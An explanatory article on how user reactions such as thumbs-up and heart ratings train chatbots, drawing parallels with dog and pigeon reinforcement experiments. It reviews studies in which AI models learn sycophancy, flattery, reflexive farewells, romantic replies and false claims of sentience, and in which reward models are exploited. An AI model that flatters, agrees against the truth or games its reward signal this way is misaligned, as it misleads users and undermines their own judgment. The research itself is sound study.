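(0.60 × 0.03) / (0.60 × 0.03 + 0.40 × 0.01) ≈ 0.82

The developer sees 82% approval for a reply that 60% of people liked. Collecting more ratings the same way would make the 82% figure more precise but no closer to 60%.

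Cobot's records show that feedback can be uneven and can change over time. Cobot took 63,123 actions during the experiment and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 people, so at most about 5% of its actions got a reaction. Of those people, 218 reacted 20 times or fewer, while the roll-call enthusiast reacted 594 times, nearly a fifth of all reactions.

Cobot's average reward fell over the five months. Isbell and colleagues suggest that users grew bored with actions they had enjoyed at first, and that they stopped reacting once Cobot had learned what they liked, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that the learning failed. The enthusiast's feedback became less frequent even though Cobot had learned to start roll calls. Similarly, a chatbot's thumbs-up count could fall because satisfied users have stopped rating it, and a reward model trained on the remaining ratings would learn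 less and less from those users.

Developers could get around this silence by recording behavior that users don't think of as feedback. Chang and colleagues paid 59 online workers to question chatbots on topics they wanted to learn more about, while software tracked their mouse movements and, through a webcam, their eyes. Reward models that used only the text predicted which of two replies a worker preferred about 55% of the time, little better than chance. A model that also used mouse and eye movements reached 64%. People tended to spend longer on replies they liked and read further into them. Mouse movements were more useful than eye movements, partly because people have to scroll through long replies.

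The researchers then used these predictions to choose pairs of replies for DPO training of eight small models. Another language model scored the models' replies on a ten-point scale. Training with text-based predictions raised the scores by 0.12 points, and training with mouse-based predictions raised them by 0.35. Adding eye movements to the mouse data reduced the gain to 0.19, although it had made the predictions more accurate.

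If a company collected such data, users who never rate anything could influence training without knowing it. Chang and colleagues warn that their work might encourage companies to track people without consent. Unlike an ordinary reward model, theirs can score a reply only after someone has read it, which limits its practical use.

### What one thumbs-up can change

OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains that the company may train on conversations from individual ChatGPT accounts unless the user opts out. If a user who has opted out rates a reply, for example with a thumbs-up, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation. By default, OpenAI doesn't train on data from business accounts or from its API, which other companies use to build on its models. It also doesn't train on temporary chats or add them to memory, according to its *Data usage for consumer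 services FAQ*.

When a Claude user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it. The company first removes the link to the user's ID, and it doesn't combine the feedback with the user's other conversations. If a user deletes a chat from their history, Anthropic leaves it out of future training but doesn't remove it from training runs already under way or models already trained. Users can therefore only partly reverse the effect of their data on training, and the developer decides whether to restore a model's earlier weights.

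One rating among many has little influence. It would make up 0.006% of the data behind Hong and colleagues' reward model. In an A/B test with 10,000 people in each group, one person returning the next day changes the group's return rate by 0.01 percentage points. But many people reacting in the same way can change a model, and so can one person who reacts constantly. Isbell and colleagues kept each Cobot user's feedback separate partly because they expected a few people to provide most of it. Developers who pool ratings could limit how many they count from each person. This would probably improve the reward model too, since Peng and colleagues found that the same amount of data worked better when it came from ten times as many users.

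A user who wants franker answers can get them sooner by asking for criticism or deleting a stored note that they dislike criticism than by pressing thumbs-down. These changes affect only that user's chatbot, but they can take effect in the next reply or the next conversation.

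## Working out what a reaction actually rewards

A developer who knows that thumbs-up ratings are used in training still doesn't know what they reward. A user may give one because the answer was correct, because it was kind, or because it came at the end of a pleasant conversation. The rating looks the same in the log each time, and training strengthens whatever regularly accompanies it. The same problem arises on a smaller scale when an experimenter rewards a dog with food, and there the experimenter can control what comes before the food and watch what the dog learns.

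### Rewards that come late

For *The Effects of Delayed Positive Reinforcement on Learning in Dogs*, Browne (2015) filmed owners at dog training clubs in New Zealand. After a dog obeyed a command to sit or lie down, the owner usually praised it first and then gave it food. The average delay was 0.62 seconds for praise and 0.98 seconds for food.

To find out whether such short delays matter, Browne tested 60 pet dogs in a pen with two boxes that smelled of food. When a dog put its head into the yellow box, a machine beeped and dropped food into a dish. Of 20 dogs that got the beep and the food at once, 12 (60%) learned to keep going back to the box. When both came a second late, 5 of 20 (25%) learned. When the beep came at once and the food a second later, 8 of 20 (40%) learned.

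Chance could explain the differences between these proportions (p = 0.079). Browne didn't assign the dogs to groups at random, and excluded 51 of the 111 dogs first recruited, some because they were distressed. The learning times are a little more convincing. Dogs that learned with immediate food took about 9 minutes on average, compared with 25 when everything was delayed and 30 when only the food was. Of the 27 dogs that failed to learn with a delay, 13 learned once Browne removed it, though by then they had also had more practice.

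Browne noticed that a second was long enough for a dog to take its head out of the box, so the food arrived while the dog was doing something else. In earlier experiments, rats and pigeons learned despite delays of about 30 seconds, but they were hungrier and had many more sessions.

Owners may also shorten the delay without knowing it. Browne filmed 21 people teaching their dogs something new. In 75% of cases, the person moved before giving any deliberate feedback, on average 0.31 seconds after the dog responded. A dog may learn that a hand going to the treat pocket means food, and the movement would then reward whatever the dog had just done.

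Even a perfectly timed reward can reinforce the wrong behavior. Browne wanted the dogs to put their heads in the box, but the machine dispensed food whenever a dog broke the beam. Two of the dogs that got their food at once learned to break it another way, Willow with the long hair on her ears and Niia with the hair around her neck, and both kept doing it until the session ended.

A delay of a few seconds before a reaction does no harm in a chatbot's log, but users can attach the reaction to the wrong reply. Suppose the third reply solves a user's problem, but the user puts a heart on the tenth, which only says goodbye. The log then records the heart as approval of the goodbye, and a reward model can't detect that the user was grateful for the third reply.

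### Food on a timer

In *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), Skinner used a clock to feed hungry pigeons at regular intervals, such as every 15 seconds, whatever they were doing. Six of the eight birds developed habits so clearly defined that two observers agreed perfectly when counting them. One bird turned counterclockwise around the cage, another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner, and two swung their heads like pendulums.

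Skinner argued that a bird does more of whatever it happened to be doing when food arrived, which makes it more likely to be doing the same thing when food next arrives. One bird's habit began as a sharp turn of the head and grew over many hours into a hop from one foot to the other, although nobody was training it to hop. After Skinner switched off the timed feeding, the bird hopped more than 10,000 times before it nearly stopped.

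Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated the procedure and recorded the birds' behavior in more detail. An observer pressed buttons to log what each pigeon did between food deliveries. Four birds got food regardless of their behavior, in some sessions every 12 seconds and in others at irregular intervals averaging 8 seconds. Just after eating, they circled, flapped their wings or pecked the floor, in a mix that varied by bird. On the 12-second schedule, all four pecked at the wall with the food opening as the next delivery approached.

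This is hard to reconcile with Skinner's explanation. The circling and flapping rarely coincided with food, so accidental rewards couldn't have maintained them. On the irregular schedule, one bird put its head in the opening just before food came, and by his account every delivery should have strengthened that behavior. But pecking replaced it after the bird moved to the regular schedule. The general pattern also hardly changed when the birds had to peck a key to get food. Staddon and Simmelhag concluded that the situation brings out behavior suited to it before any reinforcement. Steele (2019) notes that Skinner left out many details of his method, which makes it difficult to check how well the original birds fit this account.

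An odd habit in a trained chatbot could likewise come from accidental rewards or from a tendency it already had. Staddon and Simmelhag made progress by recording what the birds were doing when the food arrived. Even before training, a developer can similarly use stored conversations to see what the chatbot was doing when users reacted.

A pigeon might pick up a ritual from a few coincidences, but across a million rated replies, pure coincidences mostly cancel out and regular associations remain. If people tend to send hearts as they leave, farewells will keep getting more hearts than other messages, even if no one has ever sent a heart because of the farewell.

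### Whether attention is a reward

The usual explanation of why dogs jump up assumes that attention reinforces behavior, but experiments testing this have had mixed results. In a 2012 experiment, most dogs responded little more for four seconds of petting and praise than for nothing. Feuerbacher, Togher and Friedel, in *Social interaction can function as a reinforcer for dogs* (2023), suspected that the dogs had had enough attention because the sessions ran back to back, so they limited each session to ten trials and left at least half an hour between sessions.

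In each trial, the owner held out a hand. If the dog touched it with its nose, the owner petted and praised the dog in some sessions and did nothing in others. With 30 seconds of attention, five of seven dogs touched the hand clearly more often than when they got no response, a sixth did so less consistently, and the seventh showed no difference. Four seconds of attention increased touching in five of six dogs. In a direct comparison with four dogs, the number of touches did not differ between the two durations.

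Food was still more effective. Three dogs tried all the rewards, and all three responded faster for food. Two of them touched the hand nearly every time, whatever the reward. The third, Ninja, touched it every time for food but never more than five times in ten for attention.

Petting and praise came together in these sessions, so it's unclear which one the dogs were working for. Feuerbacher told Kinship, in *Food Is Still the Best Way to Reinforce Your Dog's Good Behavior*, that it was probably the petting, since dogs in other studies much preferred it to praise. But petting from a stranger may discourage a dog. In *Dog–Stranger Interactions Can Facilitate Canine Incursion into Wilderness* (2025), free-ranging dogs followed an unfamiliar person for longer if the person fed them. Gentle talk made little difference, and petted dogs followed for less time than dogs that got nothing.

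The setting also matters. *Dogs and wolves differ in their response allocation* (2022) describes an earlier experiment in which most pet dogs preferred food to petting, but less strongly when their owner did the petting in an unfamiliar place. The dogs had gone without food for at least an hour but had been away from their owners for at most ten minutes, which may have made them more likely to choose food.

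A dog owner has to test whether attention reinforces a particular dog's behavior. A developer doesn't need to run that test for hearts, because they become reinforcing once training gives them a positive weight. But the developer may not know which behavior a heart reinforces, since one heart covers the whole reply, including its tone, length, facts and perhaps a farewell.

### What Meta's hearts rewarded

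The most detailed public account of training on such a signal is Meta's *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to add a heart, which they do for about 0.1% of messages. The paper reports that the hearts clustered in conversations about personal writing, recommendations and bonding with the AI, and that people often used them to end a conversation warmly.

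The researchers chose hearts partly because they correlated with continued use. People whose share of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same difference in thumbs-up correlated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. But people who already like a chatbot probably send more hearts and also come back more, so this doesn't establish that the replies with hearts brought them back.

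Han and colleagues then trained a reward model on a million replies, of which 100,000 had a heart. The rest were labeled 0, including good answers to people who never send hearts. On new data, the model rated a random reply with a heart above a random reply without one 85% of the time. It was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, and many of the replies it rated highest were emotional messages or farewells.

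Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts during A/B tests. It therefore predicted hearts very well, but that is little evidence of whether the replies were good. The researchers warn against using the reward model alone because it mainly captures positive tone.

They also worried that a heart might be a response to something earlier in the conversation. To see how much this could matter, they took a public dataset in which people had picked the better of two replies, randomly deleted one reply from each pair, and trained a reward model on the rest. It was only 3% less accurate than one trained on the full pairs. This is limited reassurance about hearts, because each label in that dataset came from comparing two replies to the same request, so neither the user's mood nor the end of the conversation could favor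 one of them. Users give hearts without making such a comparison, so both could affect which replies get one.

For the main experiment, Han and colleagues trained three versions of Meta's Llama 3 70B. All three used weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, and they differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. In training, the model wrote four replies to each prompt and learned from the highest-scoring one. The researchers then gave each version to randomly chosen users, with at least a million prompts per version.

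| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Safety violations on test prompts | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase means about 1,280 hearts per million messages instead of 1,000, a difference much larger than chance would produce. The 9.7% increase is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent although many came from the same people.

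Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% in one version and 16% in the aggressive version. Those percentages are hard to interpret because a reward model's score has no natural zero, but helpfulness clearly fell more in the aggressive version.

When a user typed gibberish several times in a row, that version also said goodbye each time, wishing the person a fantastic rest of the day. Both of the heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and in one example the reply to a greeting ended the conversation at once. In the data used to train the reward model, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to have a heart, so training for hearts had taught the chatbot to say goodbye.

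### How much of the gain came from farewells

The farewells are so conspicuous that it would be easy to blame them for the whole increase. Han and colleagues' figures allow a rough check, which they don't make themselves. Suppose that "bye" messages continued to get twice the average number of hearts. In the aggressive version, their share of messages rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and each extra one replaced an ordinary message. The expected gain in hearts, as a fraction of the baseline, is then

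(0.028 − 0.0072) × (2 − 1) ≈ 0.021

The extra farewells therefore explain only about 2 of the 28 percentage points. For the moderate version, the same calculation gives a little over 1 of the 9.7 points. These messages may contribute even less, since a goodbye in reply to gibberish is unlikely to be as welcome as one at the end of a good conversation. But the count misses farewells that don't contain the word, such as "Have a wonderful day!"

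Most of the gain must have come from elsewhere, and the most likely source is tone. The heart-trained versions were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their replies were about the same length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where warmth matters more than in a request for facts. For example, when a user said thanks, the baseline replied "No worries, take care!" and the moderate version wished the user "a blessed day filled with joy, love, and positivity."

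Deleting every needless "bye" would therefore leave most of the behavior that the heart reactions had reinforced. This may or may not be a problem. Some people want a cheerful chatbot, and the study didn't measure whether the replies also became more sycophantic. But the quirk that developers notice first may be a small part of what a signal rewards, because a repeated goodbye is much easier to spot in a transcript than a slightly warmer tone.

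### Four biases in user signals

Another group at Meta reached a more cautious conclusion about the same kind of data. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The researchers trained separate models to predict five user signals: a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, written feedback, and continuing the conversation within ten minutes.

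Nie and colleagues found the predictions for thumbs-up and continuing too easy to exploit as direct rewards in reinforcement learning, even though these predictions mostly agreed with a reward model trained on paid annotators' choices when the researchers compared versions of the chatbot. After the twelfth version failed, they used the two signals only as extra scores for selecting training examples and kept the annotators' preferences as the main reward. They give four reasons for this.

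Users often give a thumbs-up to a chatbot's final answer but not to the clarifying question that came before it. A reward model trained on these ratings scores long answers above clarifying questions, even when the question made the answer possible. Nie and colleagues call this delayed feedback. The late food that Browne describes is a fairly close parallel, since in both cases the reward follows a later step instead of the useful one. But the delay here is in turns of conversation, so faster rating buttons wouldn't fix it.

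A second bias comes from people giving a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where phrases such as "thank you" and "have a good night" are common. This pattern led to Meta's farewells. It resembles the accidental pairing that Skinner proposed in animals, except that here the pairing is regular. Nie and colleagues link it to the sycophancy in ChatGPT. That link seems too broad, because wishing someone a good night is ordinary politeness, but a reward model that has learned to score pleasantries highly may also score praise highly.

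The ratio of positive to negative ratings also varies between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation. Suppose that 90% of ratings are positive in role-play and 50% in image generation, with equal numbers of ratings in each. A reward model that gave every role-play reply the same high score and every image reply the same low score would rank a liked reply above a disliked one about 74% of the time, counting ties as half. Meta's hearts also clustered in certain kinds of conversation, so some of the 0.85 for Meta's reward model may have come from recognizing the kind of conversation.

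This shortcut usually cancels out when the training program compares several replies to the same request, because it adds the same amount to each reply's score. That limits the damage it does in training. It doesn't cancel out when one reply changes the kind of conversation, for example by turning a request for advice into role-play. Dog training has no close equivalent to this shortcut, because an owner doesn't pool rewards from thousands of households that use their dogs for different things.

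The last bias is carry-over from earlier turns. Nie and colleagues found that their reward models paid too much attention to how satisfied the user already seemed and too little to the latest reply. A delighted user may give a thumbs-up to almost anything, much as Skinner's clock delivered food whatever the pigeon did. In both cases the contingency between the behavior and the reward is close to zero. (Chatbots also copy the style of earlier turns, which can make a habit grow for reasons unrelated to the rating.)

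Different signals can also reward opposite behaviors. Rewarding hearts led Meta's chatbot to wrap up conversations and ask fewer questions. Rewarding continued conversation would probably lead it to ask more questions and make it harder for users to leave. A developer who combined the two signals might get a chatbot that looked balanced on average, even though both signals rewarded the wrong thing.

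### Auditing a signal

A developer can check for these problems before training on a signal. The basic method is to list features that might attract rewards, such as praise, farewells, closing questions, exclamation marks, length and refusals, and compare how often replies with and without each feature are rewarded. The list should also include qualities the developer wants, such as accuracy, to show whether the signal rewards those too.

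The next step is to repeat the comparison for each position in the conversation. The table shows why, using invented figures for a million replies, 0.1% of which received a heart reaction.

| Position | Hearts on replies with praise | Hearts on replies without praise |
|---|---|---|
| Last reply | 300 of 100,000 (0.30%) | 300 of 100,000 (0.30%) |
| Earlier reply | 50 of 100,000 (0.05%) | 350 of 700,000 (0.05%) |
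| All replies | 350 of 200,000 (0.18%) | 650 of 800,000 (0.08%) |

Overall, replies with praise get more than twice as many hearts as replies without it. But among replies at the same point in a conversation, praise makes no difference. People in this example send hearts when they leave, and the chatbot happens to praise them more often then. A reward model trained on the pooled data could still learn to score praise highly, and the chatbot would then flatter people whose hearts were not a response to praise.

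Han and colleagues' finding that "bye" doubles the chance of a heart is a pooled figure of this kind. Learning whether people like the farewell itself would require comparing last messages with and without a goodbye.

The developer should then split the data by use in the same way. If praise is associated with more hearts overall but not within role-play, advice or coding, the signal is probably rewarding the kind of conversation rather than the praise. Splitting by the user's mood in the previous message would test for carry-over. To check for delayed feedback, the developer can count how often, in conversations that ended with a thumbs-up, an unrated clarifying question came before the rated answer.

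Rare signals make all this harder. At the baseline rates in Meta's study, a million ordinary messages would include about 7,200 with "bye", and only about 14 of those would have a heart. Sampling messages with hearts separately works better, because 100,000 of them would include roughly 1,400 with "bye", enough to split by position and use. Testing many features in many small groups will also turn up some differences by chance, so the developer should check any finding on data that wasn't used to find it.

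Someone also needs to read a sample of the rewarded replies, because a list of features covers only what its author thought of. Browne rechecked the video, found that some dogs had broken the beam a second time with their ears, neck hair or collar tags as they pulled their heads out, and removed those counts. Han and colleagues reviewed replies with heart reactions and found encouraging messages, warm endings and factual answers that seemed correct.

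Finally, the developer can test the reward model directly by adding a farewell or a compliment to replies from the middle of a conversation and scoring them again. If the scores rise, training is likely to produce more farewells or compliments, whatever users meant by their hearts. If the difference in the logs disappears after the split by position, the developer can reduce the effect by comparing each reply only with others at the same point in a conversation. If the difference remains, people may be reacting to the praise itself, and comparing replies this way won't remove the effect.

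## Checking whether people reward agreement and flattery

An audit may show that replies containing praise attract heart reactions, but it can't show how the same people would have reacted to a frank reply. Researchers can test this by having people choose between a reply that agrees with them and one that corrects them, or by randomly assigning half of a group to each kind of reply. Most of these tests used paid participants, who may not react as a chatbot's own users do. The tests found a usually modest bias toward agreement, which a well-explained correction can often overcome.

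### What raters chose in 2023

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset. In each one, a person had chosen the more helpful of two replies. GPT-4 labeled how the replies differed on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then estimated how much each feature influenced the choice:

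P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is 1 if reply A has more of the feature, −1 if reply B does, and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the weight people gave that feature. The function σ converts the sum into a probability, and a sum of zero gives 50%.

No feature changed the probability that a reply was preferred by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but people also favored truthful replies. If agreement and truthfulness each raised a reply's chances from 50% to 56%, a true reply that contradicted the user and a false one that agreed would win equally often. Training on such ratings would not favor the true reply in these cases, even though the raters value truth in general.

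The researchers also tested corrections directly, using 266 misconceptions. They compared a reply that agreed with the user, a bare correction, and a correction that explained why the user was wrong. To make the agreeing reply as persuasive as possible, they had a model write 4,096 versions and kept the one that a preference model (a reward model trained on such comparisons) scored highest.

The preference model used to train Claude 2 scored agreement above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above agreement, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored agreement higher 45% of the time. Human raters also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

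The 95% figure probably exaggerates the appeal of agreement, since the bare correction also gave less information. But the human raters did not hold the misconceptions themselves, which the researchers expected to make their judgments more reliable. People who did hold the misconceptions might therefore have chosen agreement more often. The raters also could not look anything up.

Optimizing replies to score well with the preference model had mixed effects. When the preference model picked the best of up to 32 replies, feedback on arguments became more biased toward the user's opinion, but the chosen replies were less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, feedback again became more biased, but Claude 2 also became more likely to repeat users' mistakes about who wrote a poem. The same preference model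 can therefore increase or reduce one kind of sycophancy, depending on how a developer uses it.

In a harder test, Sharma and colleagues told a model to agree with misconceptions and had the preference model choose among 4,096 of its replies. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the chosen replies were still sycophantic. An ideal judge that always preferred a truthful reply would have reduced that share to about 25%. Using the preference model was much better than no correction, but it often chose a sycophantic reply when a truthful one was available.

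### How people judge advice that takes their side

People often ask chatbots about quarrels and personal decisions, which, unlike factual misconceptions, may not have a right answer. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues compared advice from 11 models with advice from people. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In 2,000 Reddit disputes where readers had blamed the writer, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time on average.

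The comparison is limited because the endorsement rate counts only replies that clearly took a side. On 3,027 general advice questions, a typical model did so only 885 times.

The researchers ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States to see how people react to such advice. In the first two, participants imagined being in a dispute where most people thought they were wrong, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the second, the researchers also told some participants that a person had written the reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own in an eight-turn chat with a model set up to approve or disapprove.

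The table gives the estimated effect of approval compared with disapproval, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Experiment | Quality of the reply | Would use it again | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the tone | +0.64 | +0.83 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dispute, varying the stated author | +0.90 | +0.96 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
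| Real conflict, live chat | +0.46 | +0.61 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

The differences in rated quality were modest, about 9% to 15%, but the effect on people's belief that they were right was roughly two to three times as large. A developer who saw only the ratings could mistake a substantial change in people's judgment for a slightly better reply.

These experiments can't show whether people like approval or dislike disapproval, because they included no neutral reply for comparison. Cheng and colleagues found that participants often took neutral replies as approval. The distinction matters less for training, where a reply is reinforced when it scores above the alternatives, than for choosing a remedy. If people mainly dislike blunt disapproval, a kinder and better-explained correction might close much of the gap.

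Participants also said only whether they would use the model again. The experiments didn't measure whether they came back, or whether they still thought well of the advice after talking to the other person.

### Flattery that people notice

Some people react against flattery. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) reports an experiment with 224 people in which a chatbot was either complimentary or neutral in manner, and either adapted to the participant's opinion or didn't. Agreement made the chatbot seem more authentic and increased trust when its manner was neutral, but made it seem less authentic and reduced trust when it was complimentary.

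Users may therefore reward agreement most when it doesn't look like flattery. Consistent with this, participants in the study by Cheng and colleagues often described the approving model as "objective" or "fair". If users penalize obvious compliments but reward agreement that sounds impartial, training on their reactions could reduce compliments while increasing agreement. A test that measures only compliments would not detect that increase.

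People also complain about sycophancy in public. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined user discussions of ChatGPT and found that about 1.3% described a loss of trust. One person called the behavior "really annoying" and no longer trusted the chatbot's evaluations. Others valued the validation, and some compared it to a therapist's.

These comments show that opinions differ, but people who join such discussions may be unusually aware of the problem. The 1.3% is a share of discussions, so it doesn't measure how many users are dissatisfied. We also can't tell from the comments what the writers did at the time. Someone who was pleased by a compliment in March and recognized it as flattery in May may already have left a thumbs-up in the log.

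### Approval now and regret later

Anthropic's researchers have compared users' ratings with signs of later regret. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations in which Claude might distort someone's beliefs, make moral judgments for them or take over their personal decisions. They call this disempowerment potential. It is broader than sycophancy, but sycophantic validation was the most common way Claude risked distorting a user's beliefs.

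The researchers used Claude Opus 4.5 to classify more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. This may be partly because of the people or subjects involved, since the data don't show how the same user would have rated a different reply. The ratings also applied to whole conversations, so they don't identify which reply the user liked.

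The researchers then looked at the smaller group of conversations with signs of actual harm. When users had acted on the advice against their own values or adopted a moral judgment that wasn't theirs, the ratings were well below average. Some users had sent messages that Claude wrote, then said things such as "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". But when users had come to believe something false, the ratings were above average.

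This contrast is useful, but it partly follows from how the classifier worked. It often identified harmful actions from users' expressions of regret, and regretful users are unlikely to press thumbs-up. It identified false beliefs from statements such as "you've opened my eyes", which tend to come from satisfied users. The ratings therefore reflect whether users had noticed a problem more than how serious it was.

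Suppose a user asks an AI to draft a message to her former partner, likes the draft and gives it a thumbs-up. She sends the message, the conversation goes badly, and she regrets sending it. Her rating stays positive unless she returns to change it. A developer could ask a random sample of users a week later whether the advice had helped. But a user who still believed the AI's flattering account of a quarrel might say yes, so even later satisfaction doesn't prove that the advice was good.

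The other rewards a developer uses in training don't always favor the replies that users approve of. In a separate test, the researchers created 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They then chose among the answers using a standard Anthropic preference model, trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. This did not substantially change the share of replies that were disempowering. That result is better than the raw thumbs-up data would suggest, but it also means the preference model didn't correct the problem.

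### Romance and long conversations

A developer who relies on engagement signals would want to know what keeps people talking. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied 391,562 messages from 19 people whose chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. A language model labeled each message for 28 features, such as romantic interest, suicidal thoughts and claims that the chatbot was sentient.

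The researchers estimated how many messages remained in a conversation after each feature appeared, adjusting for how far into the conversation it appeared. After a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. After a message in which the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient, the rest was more than 50% longer.

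The result doesn't establish that declarations of love keep people talking. Suppose someone exchanges 200 messages in an evening of romantic role-play, then has a 20-message conversation about physics. Halfway through, 100 messages remain in the first conversation and 10 in the second. Romantic messages would therefore predict that many more messages will follow, even if the evening would have been just as long without them. A long conversation may also give people time to become affectionate, so the length could be a cause of the romance.

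The way the researchers found their participants makes the problem worse. Many came from a support group, some had appeared in news stories, and all the logs in the final sample showed signs of delusion. People who flirted with a chatbot for ten minutes and lost interest had no reason to submit their logs. Leaving them out could make romance look more strongly connected to long conversations than it is among users in general. The sample also can't show what happens without flattery, because the chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages.

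Moore and colleagues describe their results as correlations and call for research on causes. A developer could randomly assign some conversations to a chatbot that responds kindly to affection but doesn't return it, then compare the length of those conversations with the rest. The trial would need safeguards for people already attached to the chatbot.

But even a correlation that isn't causal can affect training. A reward model that predicts continued conversation could learn to favor romantic replies, just as Meta's reward model learned to favor farewells.

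### Where the bias is strongest

The evidence doesn't show that any particular group of users is more likely to reward sycophancy. In the *Science* experiments, gender, agreeableness and previous use of AI were related to how people rated the chatbot overall, but none of the traits significantly changed how much they preferred the approving version. The samples may have been too small to detect modest differences, and all the participants lived in the United States.

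Differences between subjects are clearer, but only in how often risky conversations occur. In a separate sample of 1.5 million Claude conversations from December 2025, Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe disempowerment potential in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, 5% of those on health, 5% of those on society and culture, and less than 1% of those on software development. Rating patterns, however, were similar in every subject. Relationship advice may therefore supply more of the problematic ratings mainly because it produces more of the problematic conversations.

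The 2023 experiments with misconceptions suggest that ratings also depend on how easily the rater can check the answer. Answers that agreed with the misconception did best against explained corrections on the hardest questions. A programmer can often run the code and find that a pleasant answer is wrong, while someone asking about a former partner's motives may never find out. This suggests auditing ratings by how easily users can check the answers as well as by subject.

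### Sycophancy that users didn't cause

Even where people reward agreement, their reactions may not be why a particular model agrees too much. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) tested Starling-LM, which its developers made by training OpenChat-3.5 against a reward model. They asked it to comment on poems, with and without stating the user's opinion. Its comments were more positive than those it gave with no stated opinion 70% of the time when the user liked the poem and 7% of the time when the user disliked it.

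That is a large bias, but the training added only slightly to what OpenChat-3.5 already had. When the researchers instead used Starling's reward model to choose among OpenChat's replies, the bias fell as the number of replies to choose from grew, but it rose with a different reward model, UltraRM.

Starling's reward model had learned only from AI-generated preferences, whereas UltraRM had learned partly from people. This fits the idea that human ratings caused the increase, but UltraRM was also nearly twice as large, and the researchers suggest that Starling's reward model may have been too small to learn to favor sycophancy. The Starling result shows that training against a reward model needn't add much sycophancy, but it provides little evidence about training on users' thumbs-up ratings.

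In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three families of open models: SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. They tested how often each model dropped a correct answer when challenged, sided with the user's stated opinion, and protected the user's self-image when giving personal advice. The table averages the models' scores across the three families, and higher scores mean more sycophancy.

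| Test | After pretraining | After fine-tuning on example answers | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a correct answer | 67.8% | 54.9% | 52.3% |
| Siding with the user's opinion | 71.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% |
| Protecting the user's self-image | 47.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% |

Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The average change across all nine was close to zero. The largest increases came earlier, when the models learned from example answers.

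This is good evidence that preference training doesn't cause all sycophancy, but it doesn't rule out user feedback as a cause. Unlike some commercial chatbots, these open models did not learn continuously from the reactions of a product's own users. Users' reactions can also influence the example answers that models train on. If an older chatbot wrote those answers after learning to please its users, a new model may copy its flattery without receiving any ratings.

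Some agreement comes from pretraining. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 model versions from five lineages on multiple-choice questions. They added a sentence in which someone claimed a particular answer was correct, and measured how much this reduced the model's preference for its own answer.

Suppose one model favors the correct answer over a wrong one by 20 to 1, and another favors it by 3 to 1. If a user's claim divides both odds by five, the first model still favors the correct answer by 4 to 1, but the second now favors the wrong one. Counting changed answers would make the first model look less open to influence, even though the claim influenced both equally and the first was only more certain to begin with.

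Using this measure, Yao and colleagues found that every base model already deferred to claims in the question, and gave more weight to a professor's claims than to those of someone described as unreliable. This is unsurprising in a model trained to predict human writing, and it is often sensible, since a professor's opinion is evidence.

Giving in during a conversation had a different origin. When the user objected without offering a reason or another answer, base models mostly kept their answer. Every later version gave in more often than its base model, including versions trained on example answers but not yet on preferences.

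This seems to contradict the table, in which models dropped correct answers most often straight after pretraining. The results probably differ because the studies challenged the models differently. Yang and colleagues used increasingly forceful rebuttals, some with arguments and citations, so their base models may have been deferring to apparent evidence. Yao and colleagues used a plain objection, which showed the model only that the user was displeased.

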